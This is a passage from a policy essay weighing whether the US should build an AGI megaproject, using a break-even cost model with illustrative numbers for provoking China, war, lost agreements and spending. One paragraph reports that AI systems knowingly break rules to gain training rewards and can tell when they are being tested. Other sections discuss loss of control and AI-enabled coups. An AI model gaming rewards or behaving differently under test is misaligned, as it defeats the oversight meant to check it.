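Finally, American analysts would notice the pooled chips and might conclude that China had been racing all along. Jervis gives an example of this reasoning from 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson defended the NATO treaty in the Senate. Acheson said that any country that felt threatened by the treaty should remember the biblical line that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". If Americans believe everyone knows their intentions are peaceful, any Chinese reaction looks to them like proof of aggression. Washington would then speed up its own project and might never discover that it had caused the race.

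### What visitors heard in China

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, came back from a two-week trip to China thinking that the country had plenty of technical competence but lacked the funding and the will for an AGI race. When he asked people there what might make the leadership take AGI more seriously, most said they didn't know. One suggestion was that a high-profile American state project would do it fastest, especially if it openly aimed at US dominance. Todd concluded that a Manhattan Project for AGI could easily defeat its own purpose, and that if the US went ahead anyway, it would need much stricter export controls.

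People often cite this as evidence that a megaproject would provoke China, but it is a single suggestion, and many other people in Todd's account had no answer. Nobody in the account claims to know what Xi would do.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* that the United States could easily beat China to AGI because only one side is racing. He expects that Xi would then realise his mistake, declare a national emergency and start a crash programme. Other countries would do the same, knowing that AGI was possible and having an American one to copy or steal. The United States would be a year or two ahead, but Gwern sees no plausible plan for using that lead. Sabotaging every rival would be close to war, and faster economic growth until the others caught up would hardly justify the race.

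Gwern assumes that China is a "fast follower", content to let others take the risks and then do the same thing more cheaply. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes such a plan, in which China works to catch up in chip production and relies on its strength in applying AI. Gwern got his view of China from the physicist Stephen Hsu, who had been talking to investors and scientists in Beijing. A commenter on Larks's (2024) repost of the argument, *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's Fast Follower strategy*, quoted Hsu directly. Hsu had described national plans to build data centres and make the chips for them, and confidence that China would not fall far behind in the race for AGI. He then added that government and industry were planning together to stay at the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with Gwern's claim that there was no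 race.

The best-known version of the argument is Gwern's summary of Hsu's impressions of people Hsu couldn't name. It also dates from November 2024, before DeepSeek's founder got a meeting with Xi because of R1.

Even if Gwern is right that China is a fast follower, China might still start racing once an American project succeeded, after ignoring it for years. But it would probably do the same if a private American company reached AGI first. Washington should therefore count against a megaproject only the extra chance of a race that comes from the government running it.

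### Whether the provocation has already happened

Advocates can answer that the US has provoked Beijing for years and that one more programme would make little difference. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Biden administration had already based its policy on the idea of a race to AGI and saw chips as the way to hold China back. Since then Washington has launched the Genesis Mission and taken private models off the market, and American companies have kept outspending Chinese ones. If Beijing already regards OpenAI and the Pentagon as parts of one American effort, it would learn little from an official merger.

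China may also have reasons of its own to race. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project in Wuhan to test an alternative route to AGI, in which AI agents learn by interacting with natural environments, with plans to extend it nationwide. A state research institute, Huawei and a local development zone were already working together in May 2021, more than a year before Washington's broad chip controls. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned from the Manhattan Project to invest in talent and steady research funding. The Wuhan project and these investments suggest that some Chinese work on AGI would continue whatever Washington did, but they don't amount to an attempt to reach AGI first, since a country could do both to have better factories.

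An advocate who says that China has already reacted must explain why the reaction is so hard to see. If chip controls and American spending had already pushed Beijing into racing, p should be high, but China has no visible central project and has restricted imports of American chips. China's leaders may be hard to provoke, which would make a megaproject fairly safe. Or nothing so far may have looked to them like an American attempt to seize AGI, and a megaproject would be the first real test of whether they can be provoked.

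Others accept that a megaproject would provoke China and want it anyway. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* examines the thesis that developing AI powerful enough to dominate is America's best bet even if rivals launch their own programmes in response. That depends on how much provoking them adds to the downsides of building it.

### Correcting the break-even probability

From here on, let p be the probability that China races if the United States does not build. Let D be the amount by which building raises that probability, and K the cost to the United States of China racing once the United States has built. Provocation then adds D × K to the expected cost of building, so Washington should build if

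pM > (1 − p)F + D × K

Rearranging as before gives the corrected rule:

p > (F + D × K) / (F + M)

K is the difference between the two costs in the "build" row of the table of total costs. The sceptic's costs are 50 if China is racing and 34 if it is not, so his K is 16. The hawk puts the programme's own harm at 4 units in both cases, so his costs are 32 + 10 + 4 = 46 if China is racing and 10 + 4 = 14 if it is not, and his K is 32.

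A racing China does 32 units of harm whatever Washington builds. That harm cancelled out of the original rule, but it counts in K because building now makes China more likely to race. The sceptic's K is smaller than the hawk's because the sceptic already expects a needless megaproject to do great damage, so a provoked race makes less difference to her.

| Rise in the probability of racing (D) | Sceptic's break-even, K = 16 | Hawk's break-even, K = 32 | Hawk's break-even if K = 16 |
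|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

In the last column, the hawk puts the unavoidable harm from a racing China at 16 units instead of 32. His F and M stay the same, but K falls by half.

The sceptic's last figure needs a further correction. The formula gives 28.8/36 = 0.80, but it assumes that building raises the probability of a race by 0.3, which is impossible when p is above 0.7. In that range, building makes a race certain, and her loss is 50 units. Her expected loss from not building is 10 + 52p, which reaches 50 at the corrected figure of about 0.77.

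Provocation matters much more to the hawk. With D at 0.3 and K at 32, his break-even probability is above 0.6, the top of the range the evidence supports (0.05 to 0.6), so he should not build. With p at 0.25, he favoured building by only one unit of expected loss, and a D of just over 0.03 reverses that preference. Even with p at 0.6, he should not build if D is more than 0.25.

A megaproject improves the US's odds in a race but also makes a race more likely. With p at 0.25 and no megaproject, the overall chance of losing to China is 0.25 × 0.30, or 7.5 per cent. A megaproject that provoked nobody would reduce it to 2.5 per cent. If D is 0.3, the chance of a race rises to 0.55, and the chance of losing falls only to 5.5 per cent. Building would then be worthwhile for the hawk only if the harm from losing were more than 530 units, rather than the 100 he assumed. Someone who puts the harm that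 high has a consistent case for racing despite the provocation.

If F already includes the risk of provoking China, the correction will count that risk twice unless the analyst removes it from F. The formula also assumes that a race America provoked would be as harmful as one China started by itself. A provoked China would start later, so its chance of winning might be lower and K somewhat smaller. If building the megaproject deterred China instead, D would be negative and the break-even probability would fall. For the sceptic, a D of −0.1 would lower it from 0.67 to 0.62.

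### How large D might be

Most of D comes from the possibility that China's leaders are not yet trying to reach AGI first but would start in response to a US megaproject. A middling estimate from the earlier evidence is a 0.35 probability that they are already trying, which leaves 0.65 that they are not, and a 0.75 probability that China has the means if they are trying. If c is the probability that a megaproject would change their minds, D is 0.65 × c × 0.75, or about 0.49c.

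A D of 0.3 therefore requires c to be about 0.6. That seems high for a leadership that has watched American AI policy for years without visibly starting a race, but nobody has good evidence either way. A much smaller c would change the hawk's decision. With these estimates p is about 0.26, and he should decide against building if c is more than about 0.08, or 0.16 if K is 16. To justify building, he would have to be very confident that a megaproject wouldn't push China into racing.

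China's response to chip controls is the best evidence so far of how it might react to a US megaproject. Graylin reports that the controls and the blacklisting of Chinese companies have replaced tariffs as China's main grievance. Chinese laboratories have adapted by training abroad, linking weaker chips into large clusters and making their models more efficient. Yet they still describe AGI as one long-term goal among several. Four years of pressure have produced resentment and a drive for self-sufficiency, but no known crash programme to reach AGI first.

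This could mean that D is small, since China tolerated a serious attempt to hold back its AI industry without starting a race. But Beijing did respond to Washington's chip restrictions by putting its effort into chips. If China tends to respond in kind, it would answer a US AGI project with its own, and its reaction to the chip controls would be a poor guide to D.

The Genesis Mission is a weaker test because it does not aim to build AGI, so Beijing had little reason to be alarmed. No central Chinese AGI project has come to light in the year since its launch, despite the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Grand language alone is therefore probably not enough to start a race.

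Analysts could learn more from what China does right after American announcements. Evidence that D is large would include Party documents citing an American project as the reason for a Chinese one, an end to the limits on importing Nvidia's H200 chips, or an order to move chips from scattered local data centres to a single laboratory. D would probably be small if these changes began before any American move, or if an American programme much larger than Genesis caused none of them.

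One possible sign came in July 2026, when, as Graylin notes, the press reported that Beijing was considering restricting exports of its most advanced AI models, a month after Washington used export controls on Anthropic's. Beijing may have been copying Washington, but the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin they had felt no government pressure to close their models. He suggests that they may not yet know of the plan, that officials may disagree about it, or that the restrictions may be narrower than the reports implied.

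## What else a needless megaproject would cost

Even if an American crash programme had no effect on China's plans, it could damage talks with Beijing, raise the risk of war, speed up the development of dangerous systems, give a few people too much power at home, and use up money and talent. If China is not racing, the sceptic puts the programme's own harm at 24 units and the hawk puts it at 4, but so far neither has said what their figure includes.

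### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at a two-day summit in Beijing in May 2026, with little result. Trump said afterwards that they had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails", according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). When reporters asked what kind, he said "standard guardrails". Nobody signed anything, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* thought China had a real incentive to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, but also expected Beijing to keep pushing AI agents because Beijing saw them as a chance to leap ahead.

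During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the US and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for all AI, with the next meeting due by November. They also agreed to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which some people compared to the Cold War "red telephone". The terms are in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) summarises them in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* and notes that it was unclear what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other.

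Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and each government gave its own account. The Chinese account is a report by the state news agency Xinhua, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). In it, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The report does not mention guardrails, the September dialogue or any military pledge.

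Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the American account to CNBC the next day. He said the two presidents had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports an agreement to establish minimum guardrails for AI, but neither Xinhua's report nor Bessent's remarks confirm it.

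| Item | Evidence for it | How firm it is | Likely effect of a US crash programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | White House, September | Agreed, with unclear rules | Would probably survive |
| AI dialogue | White House, September | Agreed, with a deadline for the next meeting | Might continue with less to discuss |
| Humans in military decisions | Bessent, November | A spoken pledge that Xinhua does not mention | Would come under strain |
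| "Minimum guardrails" | BigGo Finance, November | Very weak | Would probably lapse |
| Keeping AI under human control | Xi, November | An aim, not a commitment | Would remain an aim but be harder to act on |

The incident channel would probably survive because rivals need one most when they distrust each other. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, during an arms race. Bessent insisted that competition over AI would not affect the military pledge. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would speed up the automation of warfare and leave less time for decisions in a crisis. A country falling behind might be tempted to let machines decide, as the Soviet Union partly did with its "dead hand" system for launching nuclear weapons.

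The dialogue with China is more vulnerable. American officials could still talk about criminals misusing AI, but Chinese officials would probably want to talk mainly about the secret programme, and the Americans could hardly explain its methods to the country it was meant to beat.

The talks have already survived a good deal of rivalry. The Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Xi still asked for coordination. But analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) call the détente fragile and expect the new restrictions to test it. Washington's aims for the talks are also limited. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026), so the United States would probably not sign an agreement on such regulation even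 without a megaproject.

Most of the loss would therefore come from agreements the two countries might otherwise have reached later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety agreement would be worth 15 units if China is not racing, and that a megaproject would cut the chance of reaching one from 0.3 to 0.1. The expected loss is 0.2 × 15 = 3 units. If the hawk had left this loss out of his F, adding it would raise F from 4 to 7 and his break-even probability from 0.20 to 7/23, or about 0.30.

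Some cooperation can continue during a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that joint safety research might succeed where limits on development failed, because no country wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A megaproject could share its safety methods in the same way, but only if its managers could separate them from the methods that made its models more capable.

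### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. They take two assumptions from the people who want a race: that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence would mean. They do not defend these assumptions, but try to show that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to end badly.

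If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. If the project survived, its makers might lose control of a system strong enough to defeat any army. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have as great an advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman describe these dangers as successive barriers a country would have to get past to win.

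They also give an example in which building looks rational. The United States estimates a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so a government that cared only about its own survival would build.

The example leaves out the other two barriers, war and a takeover at home. Suppose, using invented figures, that their chances are 5 and 10 per cent, and that each would be as bad as losing control. The chance of getting past all three barriers is then 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.77, so building carries a 23 per cent chance of disaster, which is worse than taking the 20 per cent risk from China.

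If China is not racing, there is no 20 per cent risk to offset the megaproject's 23 per cent risk. But American companies might still build superintelligence and lose control of it without a megaproject. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the megaproject adds only 13 percentage points of risk, and F should include only those 13 points.

The same correction weakens two steps in the argument. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI could get decisively ahead of every army and every other AI only if it improved extremely fast, perhaps by doing its own research, and that such speed would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. That is plausible, but a private laboratory would face the same problem. They also fear that a government project would put overwhelming power in a few hands, while Aschenbrenner fears a chief executive with the same power. A megaproject would probably concentrate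 power further by merging laboratories that might otherwise have kept each other in check, but some of the danger would exist without it.

The argument is also about superintelligence, not AGI. Katzke and Futerman accept that a country might benefit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if it wasn't the first to build it. If AGI led to superintelligence only slowly, other countries could keep up and China would have less reason to attack, but the United States would also lose less by coming second. Someone who rejects the idea of a decisive advantage should therefore lower both F and M, which might hardly change the break-even probability.

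Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. They show that a race would raise the danger, but not by how much, so we cannot conclude from their argument alone that F is larger than M.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung (October 2026), reaches a similar conclusion with a different list of risks: a rival overtakes the United States, a race causes a war, and humanity loses control of AI. It mentions dictatorship at home only briefly. The first risk does not belong in F, because a China that is not racing will not overtake the United States unless the megaproject provokes it into racing.

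Its evidence on loss of control is more recent. AI systems already break rules knowingly to obtain rewards in training, and the most capable ones can often tell when someone is testing them. A hurried programme would have less time to check whether a model that passed its tests would behave as well outside them. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043.

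The paper also quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials in a race might accept a "double-digit risk of losing control" if the alternative was to fall behind. Officials could accept just as much risk even if China were not racing, because they act on what they believe about China.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead over China would make the United States safer, since it could use some of that time to work on alignment. If the alarm about China were false, the lead would be longer than the project's managers realised. But they would slow down only if they knew that, and even then they might carry on, as the Manhattan Project did.

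### Sabotage and preventive attack

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a system of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction. It is meant to stop any country from trying to gain sole control of superintelligence, because that country would expect its rivals to disable the project, first with cyberattacks and perhaps, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. If the system worked, a megaproject would be pointless, because China would not let it succeed.

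*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI project. Bombing data centres would be more certain to work but much more dangerous. Citing a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, the paper says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over something that looks harmless. Superintelligence does not exist yet, so many leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and China might take a similar risk if it could see that American AI was improving itself very fast.

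Katzke and Futerman are more worried. They think China might expect to be able to keep a limited attack from escalating, which would make attacking more tempting. They cite a war game about a race to advanced AI in which the countries that were behind regularly started a military conflict. This is weak evidence, since the players know from the start that AI will matter enormously. A better point is that tight security would concentrate the project's chips and researchers in a few places, where a single attack could do more damage. Looser security would give China less reason to attack, because it could keep up by stealing the results.

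They name three conditions under which a US project would not create a serious risk of war:

- China has not noticed how important superintelligence is.
- The United States can hide its progress.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning the race itself.

They consider the second unlikely, because spies and satellites would notice the data centres and their electricity use. The third would require a very close race, with no time to spare for safety. They dismiss the first because, they argue, the United States would then have no reason to race. But in a false alarm, the United States builds because it wrongly believes China is racing. If China's leaders are staying out of the race because they do not take superintelligence seriously, they have little reason to attack a project to build it. The risk of war is therefore smallest in one of the situations where the megaproject is least needed.

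A China that wanted superintelligence but could not build it would be more dangerous, because it would understand the threat and have no hope of winning. It would still count as not racing. With the middling estimates used earlier (a 0.35 chance that China's leaders are trying to reach AGI first and a 0.75 chance that they have the means if they are), the probability of this case is 0.35 × 0.25, or about 0.09. That is roughly 12 per cent of the probability that China is not racing. If such a China were three times as likely to attack as a racing one, and a China that was not trying to reach AGI first would never attack, the average risk of attack from a non-racing China would be 0.12 × 3 = 0.36 times the risk from a racing one. So the risk of attack is larger if China is racing, but F must still include some risk of attack.

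War could also start without a deliberate attack on the project. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side could enter a crisis believing it was stronger. Competition over AI would add to the tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Some analysts fear that AI could find a country's submarines and mobile missiles, which would leave that country unable to retaliate. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this, because countermeasures might defeat even a superintelligence. But the fear of losing its deterrent might be enough to make a government attack too early.

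If a megaproject raised the chance of war by one percentage point, and that war would be twice as bad as losing the race (200 units), the project would add 0.01 × 200 = 2 units of expected harm, half the total the hawk had allowed for.

### Money, people and research

Aschenbrenner, an advocate of the project, expects Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars. This is only a forecast, but the amount is on the scale of what companies already spend. The four American technology giants plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, and at that rate they would spend a trillion dollars in about eighteen months.

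The cost of a megaproject is only its spending beyond what the companies would have spent anyway. If the government took over data centres that they were already building, much of the money would change hands without anyone using more chips or electricity. Some of the new data centres would also remain useful after the project ended.

Suppose the extra spending came to $2 trillion. The hawk scores the harm of losing the race at 100 units. If defeat would be as bad as losing ten years of US output, or roughly $300 trillion, the extra spending equals about 0.7 units and raises his break-even probability only from 0.20 to 0.23. If defeat would be as bad as losing one year's output, the spending equals 6.7 units and raises it from 0.20 to 0.53. The expense is therefore a minor objection for people who think AGI will decide the future of the world, but a serious one for those who expect it to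 be another important technology.

A megaproject's security measures could also lose it talented researchers, who may be harder to replace than money. Katzke and Futerman suggest that isolating the project's computers and keeping its staff under close surveillance could put off some of the best researchers. Many people at American AI laboratories were born abroad, some of them in China, and might not get security clearance. Some of the researchers the project lost might go to laboratories in other countries.

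A crash programme would also compete with other research for chips, electricity and engineers. Katzke and Futerman mention medical research as one of the safer uses of AI that could lose out. The Genesis Mission could also suffer, since it depends on the same hardware and some of the same companies. Advocates can argue that AGI might still speed up medicine more than the displaced research would have. But private companies might deliver the same benefit without a megaproject, so it would count in the megaproject's favour only if the megaproject delivered it sooner or more safely.

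### Sorting the costs

Some of these costs arise only if China is not racing, some are the same either way, and some are larger if China is racing. The table splits the sceptic's invented totals of 24 and 8 units. It leaves out the harm of provoking a race because the correction D × K already covers it.

| Cost of building | Units if China is not racing | Units if China is racing | When it arises |
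|---|---|---|---|
| Lost chance of an agreement with China | 3 | 0 | Only if China is not racing |
| Needless hurry and secrecy | 15 | 0 | Only if China is not racing |
| Money, people and diverted research | 2 | 2 | Either way |
| Concentrated power at home | 3 | 3 | Either way |
| Sabotage, attack and war | 1 | 3 | Larger if China is racing |
| Total | 24 | 8 | |

The sceptic again assumes that a real race would bring the hurry and secrecy even without a megaproject. Someone who thought a megaproject would make even a real race more reckless would put a positive number in the second column.

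F should include everything in the column for a China that is not racing. That includes the unit for war, even though war is more likely if China is racing, and the five units for costs that are the same either way. The costs in the column for a racing China reduce M, because a megaproject that does harm during a race is less worth having.

This has a surprising effect on the break-even probability. Suppose an analyst discovers a new cost that is x units if China is not racing and y units if it is. F rises by x and M falls by y, so the break-even probability becomes:

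(F + x) / (F + M + x − y)

The next table adds 3 units to the cost of building if China is not racing, and 0, 3 or 6 units if it is.

| New cost | Sceptic's break-even | Hawk's break-even | Hawk's break-even if building also raises the chance of a race by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 3 units only if China is not racing | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 units either way | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.51 |
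| 3 units if China is not racing, 6 if it is | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.62 |

The costs that most weaken the case for building are those that grow if China is racing, because they make building worse whether or not it is. An opponent of the megaproject who focuses on how wasteful it would be without a rival may be leaving out better arguments. In the last row, the hawk's break-even probability is slightly above 0.6, the highest estimate of p that the evidence supports, so he should not build.

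### Whether a government project could be safer

Advocates can reply that a megaproject would remove some dangers. American companies compete with one another as well as with China, so each has a reason to release its next model first. A single public project would end the competition among them. It could apply one set of safety rules, guard its models better and delay a dangerous system without losing customers. If China is not racing, no foreign rival would force the project to hurry either.

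The reply addresses the largest item in the sceptic's table, the 15 units for needless hurry and secrecy. Suppose it convinces her that ending competition between the companies would save 8 units if China is not racing and 2 if it is. F then falls from 24 to 16 and M rises from 12 to 14, so her break-even probability falls from 0.67 to 16/30, or about 0.53. That is within the range of 0.05 to 0.6, so her decision would now depend on how likely she thinks it is that China is racing.

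The savings may not be that large. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to slow down without a merger, so the companies are not always as reckless as the reply assumes. A secret project would also get less outside scrutiny than private models do. And a government is not necessarily more careful than a company. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says the Trump administration has shown little concern for alignment, citing the dismissals of early 2025, which it says removed most federal employees working on AI. The safety accord Trump signed in September 2026 suggests his administration now takes the subject more seriously, although the accord's promises are voluntary.

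A careful project might also be slow. The sceptic assumed that a megaproject would cut the chance of losing a race from 30 per cent to 10. If the extra care meant cutting it only to 20 per cent, the expected harm from losing would be 20 units instead of 10. M would fall from 14 to 4, and her break-even probability would rise to 16/20, or 0.80. The safety measures would then make the megaproject less harmful in a false alarm but harder to justify overall. To keep both advantages, its managers would have to go slowly if China was not racing and quickly if it was, so they would need to know which was true.

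## What not building would cost if China is racing

The sceptic and the hawk both put the harm of losing a race to China at 100 units, and both expect a megaproject to cut the chance of losing from 30 per cent to 10 per cent. Neither has defended these numbers, and many advocates would say 100 units is much too low.

### The case for building

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that the first country to have superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition barely matched its numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 or 30 years in technology such as guided bombs, sensors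 and early stealth aircraft. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because automated researchers might do decades of weapons development in a few years.

He expects the advantage to work even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find its submarines, mouse-sized drones would sabotage its missiles, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile.

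A Chinese victory might also be permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a coup, but robots programmed to obey one leader would do neither. Countries usually recover from lost wars, so if Aschenbrenner is right, a Chinese victory would be worse than even a terrible war.

He also wants the United States to have a lead so that it has time to work on safety. He thinks it would rush ahead whatever the danger if its lead were only two months, but with two years it could pause for six months at a critical point or move much of its computing power to alignment research. He doubts that a treaty could secure that time instead, because governments that understood the danger would also see how much they could gain by winning the race, and one that cheated could pull ahead within months.

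Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) disagree about the speed of AGI development in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when no government knows how far its rivals have got. She compares it with 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were unsure of each other's strength and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would leave less time for a disastrous misjudgement. Once AGI existed, it might help governments predict how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade.

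Suppose shortening this period is worth 3 units whether or not China is racing. F then falls by 3 and M rises by 3, which lowers the hawk's break-even probability from 0.20 to 0.05 and the sceptic's from 0.67 to 0.58. But Kreps assumes that rivals can follow each other's progress through published test results and the scale of their computing, so her argument fits private companies that publish their results better than it fits a secret programme. A megaproject on a secure site would hide much of this information, making the period shorter but more uncertain. If the net effect were 3 units of harm, the break-even probabilities would instead rise to 0.35 and 0.75.

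Miles Brundage, who writes about AI policy in the same collection, thinks speed itself is the danger. He points out that companies once held back some new models for months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers only days or weeks.

### Breaking M into parts

M depends on how much a megaproject would change the result of a race. Let q₀ be the chance that China gets to AGI first without a US megaproject, and q₁ the chance that it does so with one. Let H be the harm of China being first, and Y the harm that the programme itself does during a race. Then:

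M = (q₀ − q₁) × H − Y

For the sceptic, M is (0.30 − 0.10) × 100 − 8 = 12. The hawk's Y is 4 rather than 8, so his M is 16.

Suppose that a Chinese victory would do 120 units of harm, but a megaproject would cut the chance of it only from 0.30 to 0.20. The megaproject would then prevent 0.10 × 120 = 12 units of expected harm. Subtracting Y leaves M at 4 for the sceptic and 8 for the hawk. Both have less reason to build than before, even though they now think a Chinese victory would be worse.

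M can be small even when H is enormous. If a Chinese victory would do 1,000 units of harm and the megaproject would cut the chance of it by one percentage point, M is only 10. M is also small if China is unlikely to win even without the megaproject. With q₀ at 0.02 and H at 120, a megaproject that eliminated that chance would prevent 2.4 units of harm, less than even the hawk expects the megaproject to cause.

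### What a megaproject would add

American companies already lead, so q₀ − q₁ depends on what a government could do that they could not. Most obviously, it could provide more computing power. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) considers a project that pools the private sector's AI chips and spends $244 billion a year, about the same share of national output as the Apollo programme at its peak. It estimates that by the end of 2027 the project could train a model with 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4, about two years ahead of the trend. The project would need the equivalent of 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips and 7.4 gigawatts of power, more than New York City uses on average. The government could get the power by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets it move its orders ahead of other customers'.

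Private spending has since overtaken the funding proposed in this plan. Four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026, more than two and a half times Berg and Ho's annual budget. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts total capital spending on AI at close to $1 trillion a year. Extra money would also take time to have an effect. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and that Meta's largest planned data centre will take four or five.

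Pooling is more promising because, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. Berg and Ho reckon that pooling would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. Training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, so that is roughly a year's growth. But Epoch expects the leading laboratories' share to rise, so pooling will probably add less later. The extra computing power would also bring less than a year's progress, because researchers have to run smaller experiments one after another before they can trust a very large training run.

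A merger could also slow the work. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warns of more bureaucracy, fewer independent ideas, and Chinese attempts to hold the project back, perhaps by blockading Taiwan. If China were already racing, it might respond by merging its own laboratories, and it might do so faster than the United States. This would raise q₁ rather than D, because D covers only a race that the megaproject provokes.

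A single project could be more or less secure than several companies. It would have fewer systems to defend and more government help, but it would also give thieves a stronger reason to attack, and to attack sooner. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several companies do now. Forethought also notes that Washington could provide or require strong security at separate companies. If it would do that without a megaproject, advocates cannot count the improvement as a benefit of building one.

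China is several months behind, so something would have to change for it to win. The table divides the 30 per cent chance among three ways this could happen, again with invented numbers.

| How China could get there first | Without a megaproject | With a successful megaproject | With a disappointing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| It steals a leading model and improves it faster | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| American development slows or stalls | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
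| Its own researchers find a better method | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

With H at 100 and the disappointing project, M is 2 for the sceptic and 6 for the hawk, and their break-even probabilities rise to 0.92 and 0.40.

The chance of an American slowdown is easy to exaggerate, because Anthropic and OpenAI could drop their September pledges without any order from Washington if a Chinese laboratory caught up. The risk of theft is the better argument for a government project, provided the project would be more secure than the companies.

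### Whether a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security whose top level can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state. AI companies were generally at level two or three in 2025 and had no quick way to reach level four or five. A follower also benefits if each increase in computing power brings a smaller improvement, because the leader must then spend more and more to pull ahead. The follower can also train on the leader's outputs.

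Aschenbrenner wants a government project partly to prevent theft, and he also says that someone could explain the key algorithms in a one-hour call. If so, guarding the model weights is not enough, because a two-year lead would last only as long as everyone who knew the algorithms kept them secret.

Advocates can reply that a large enough lead sustains itself. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the view that AI will eventually reach a point where the leader can keep or extend its advantage indefinitely. It cites Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who thinks a temporary lead might become durable. If AI were rapidly improving itself, a stolen model could be out of date before the thieves had it running.

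A country that stole an American model would also need chips to run it. Brundage expects other countries to be close behind the United States because of weak security, but to have limited computing power for adapting and running what they steal. If China had a copy of the best American model and a fifth as many chips as the United States, it could run only a fifth as many automated researchers. This is a good reason to think an American lead could survive some theft. It is a weaker argument for the megaproject, because American companies would have more chips than China even without it.

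### Whether being first brings domination

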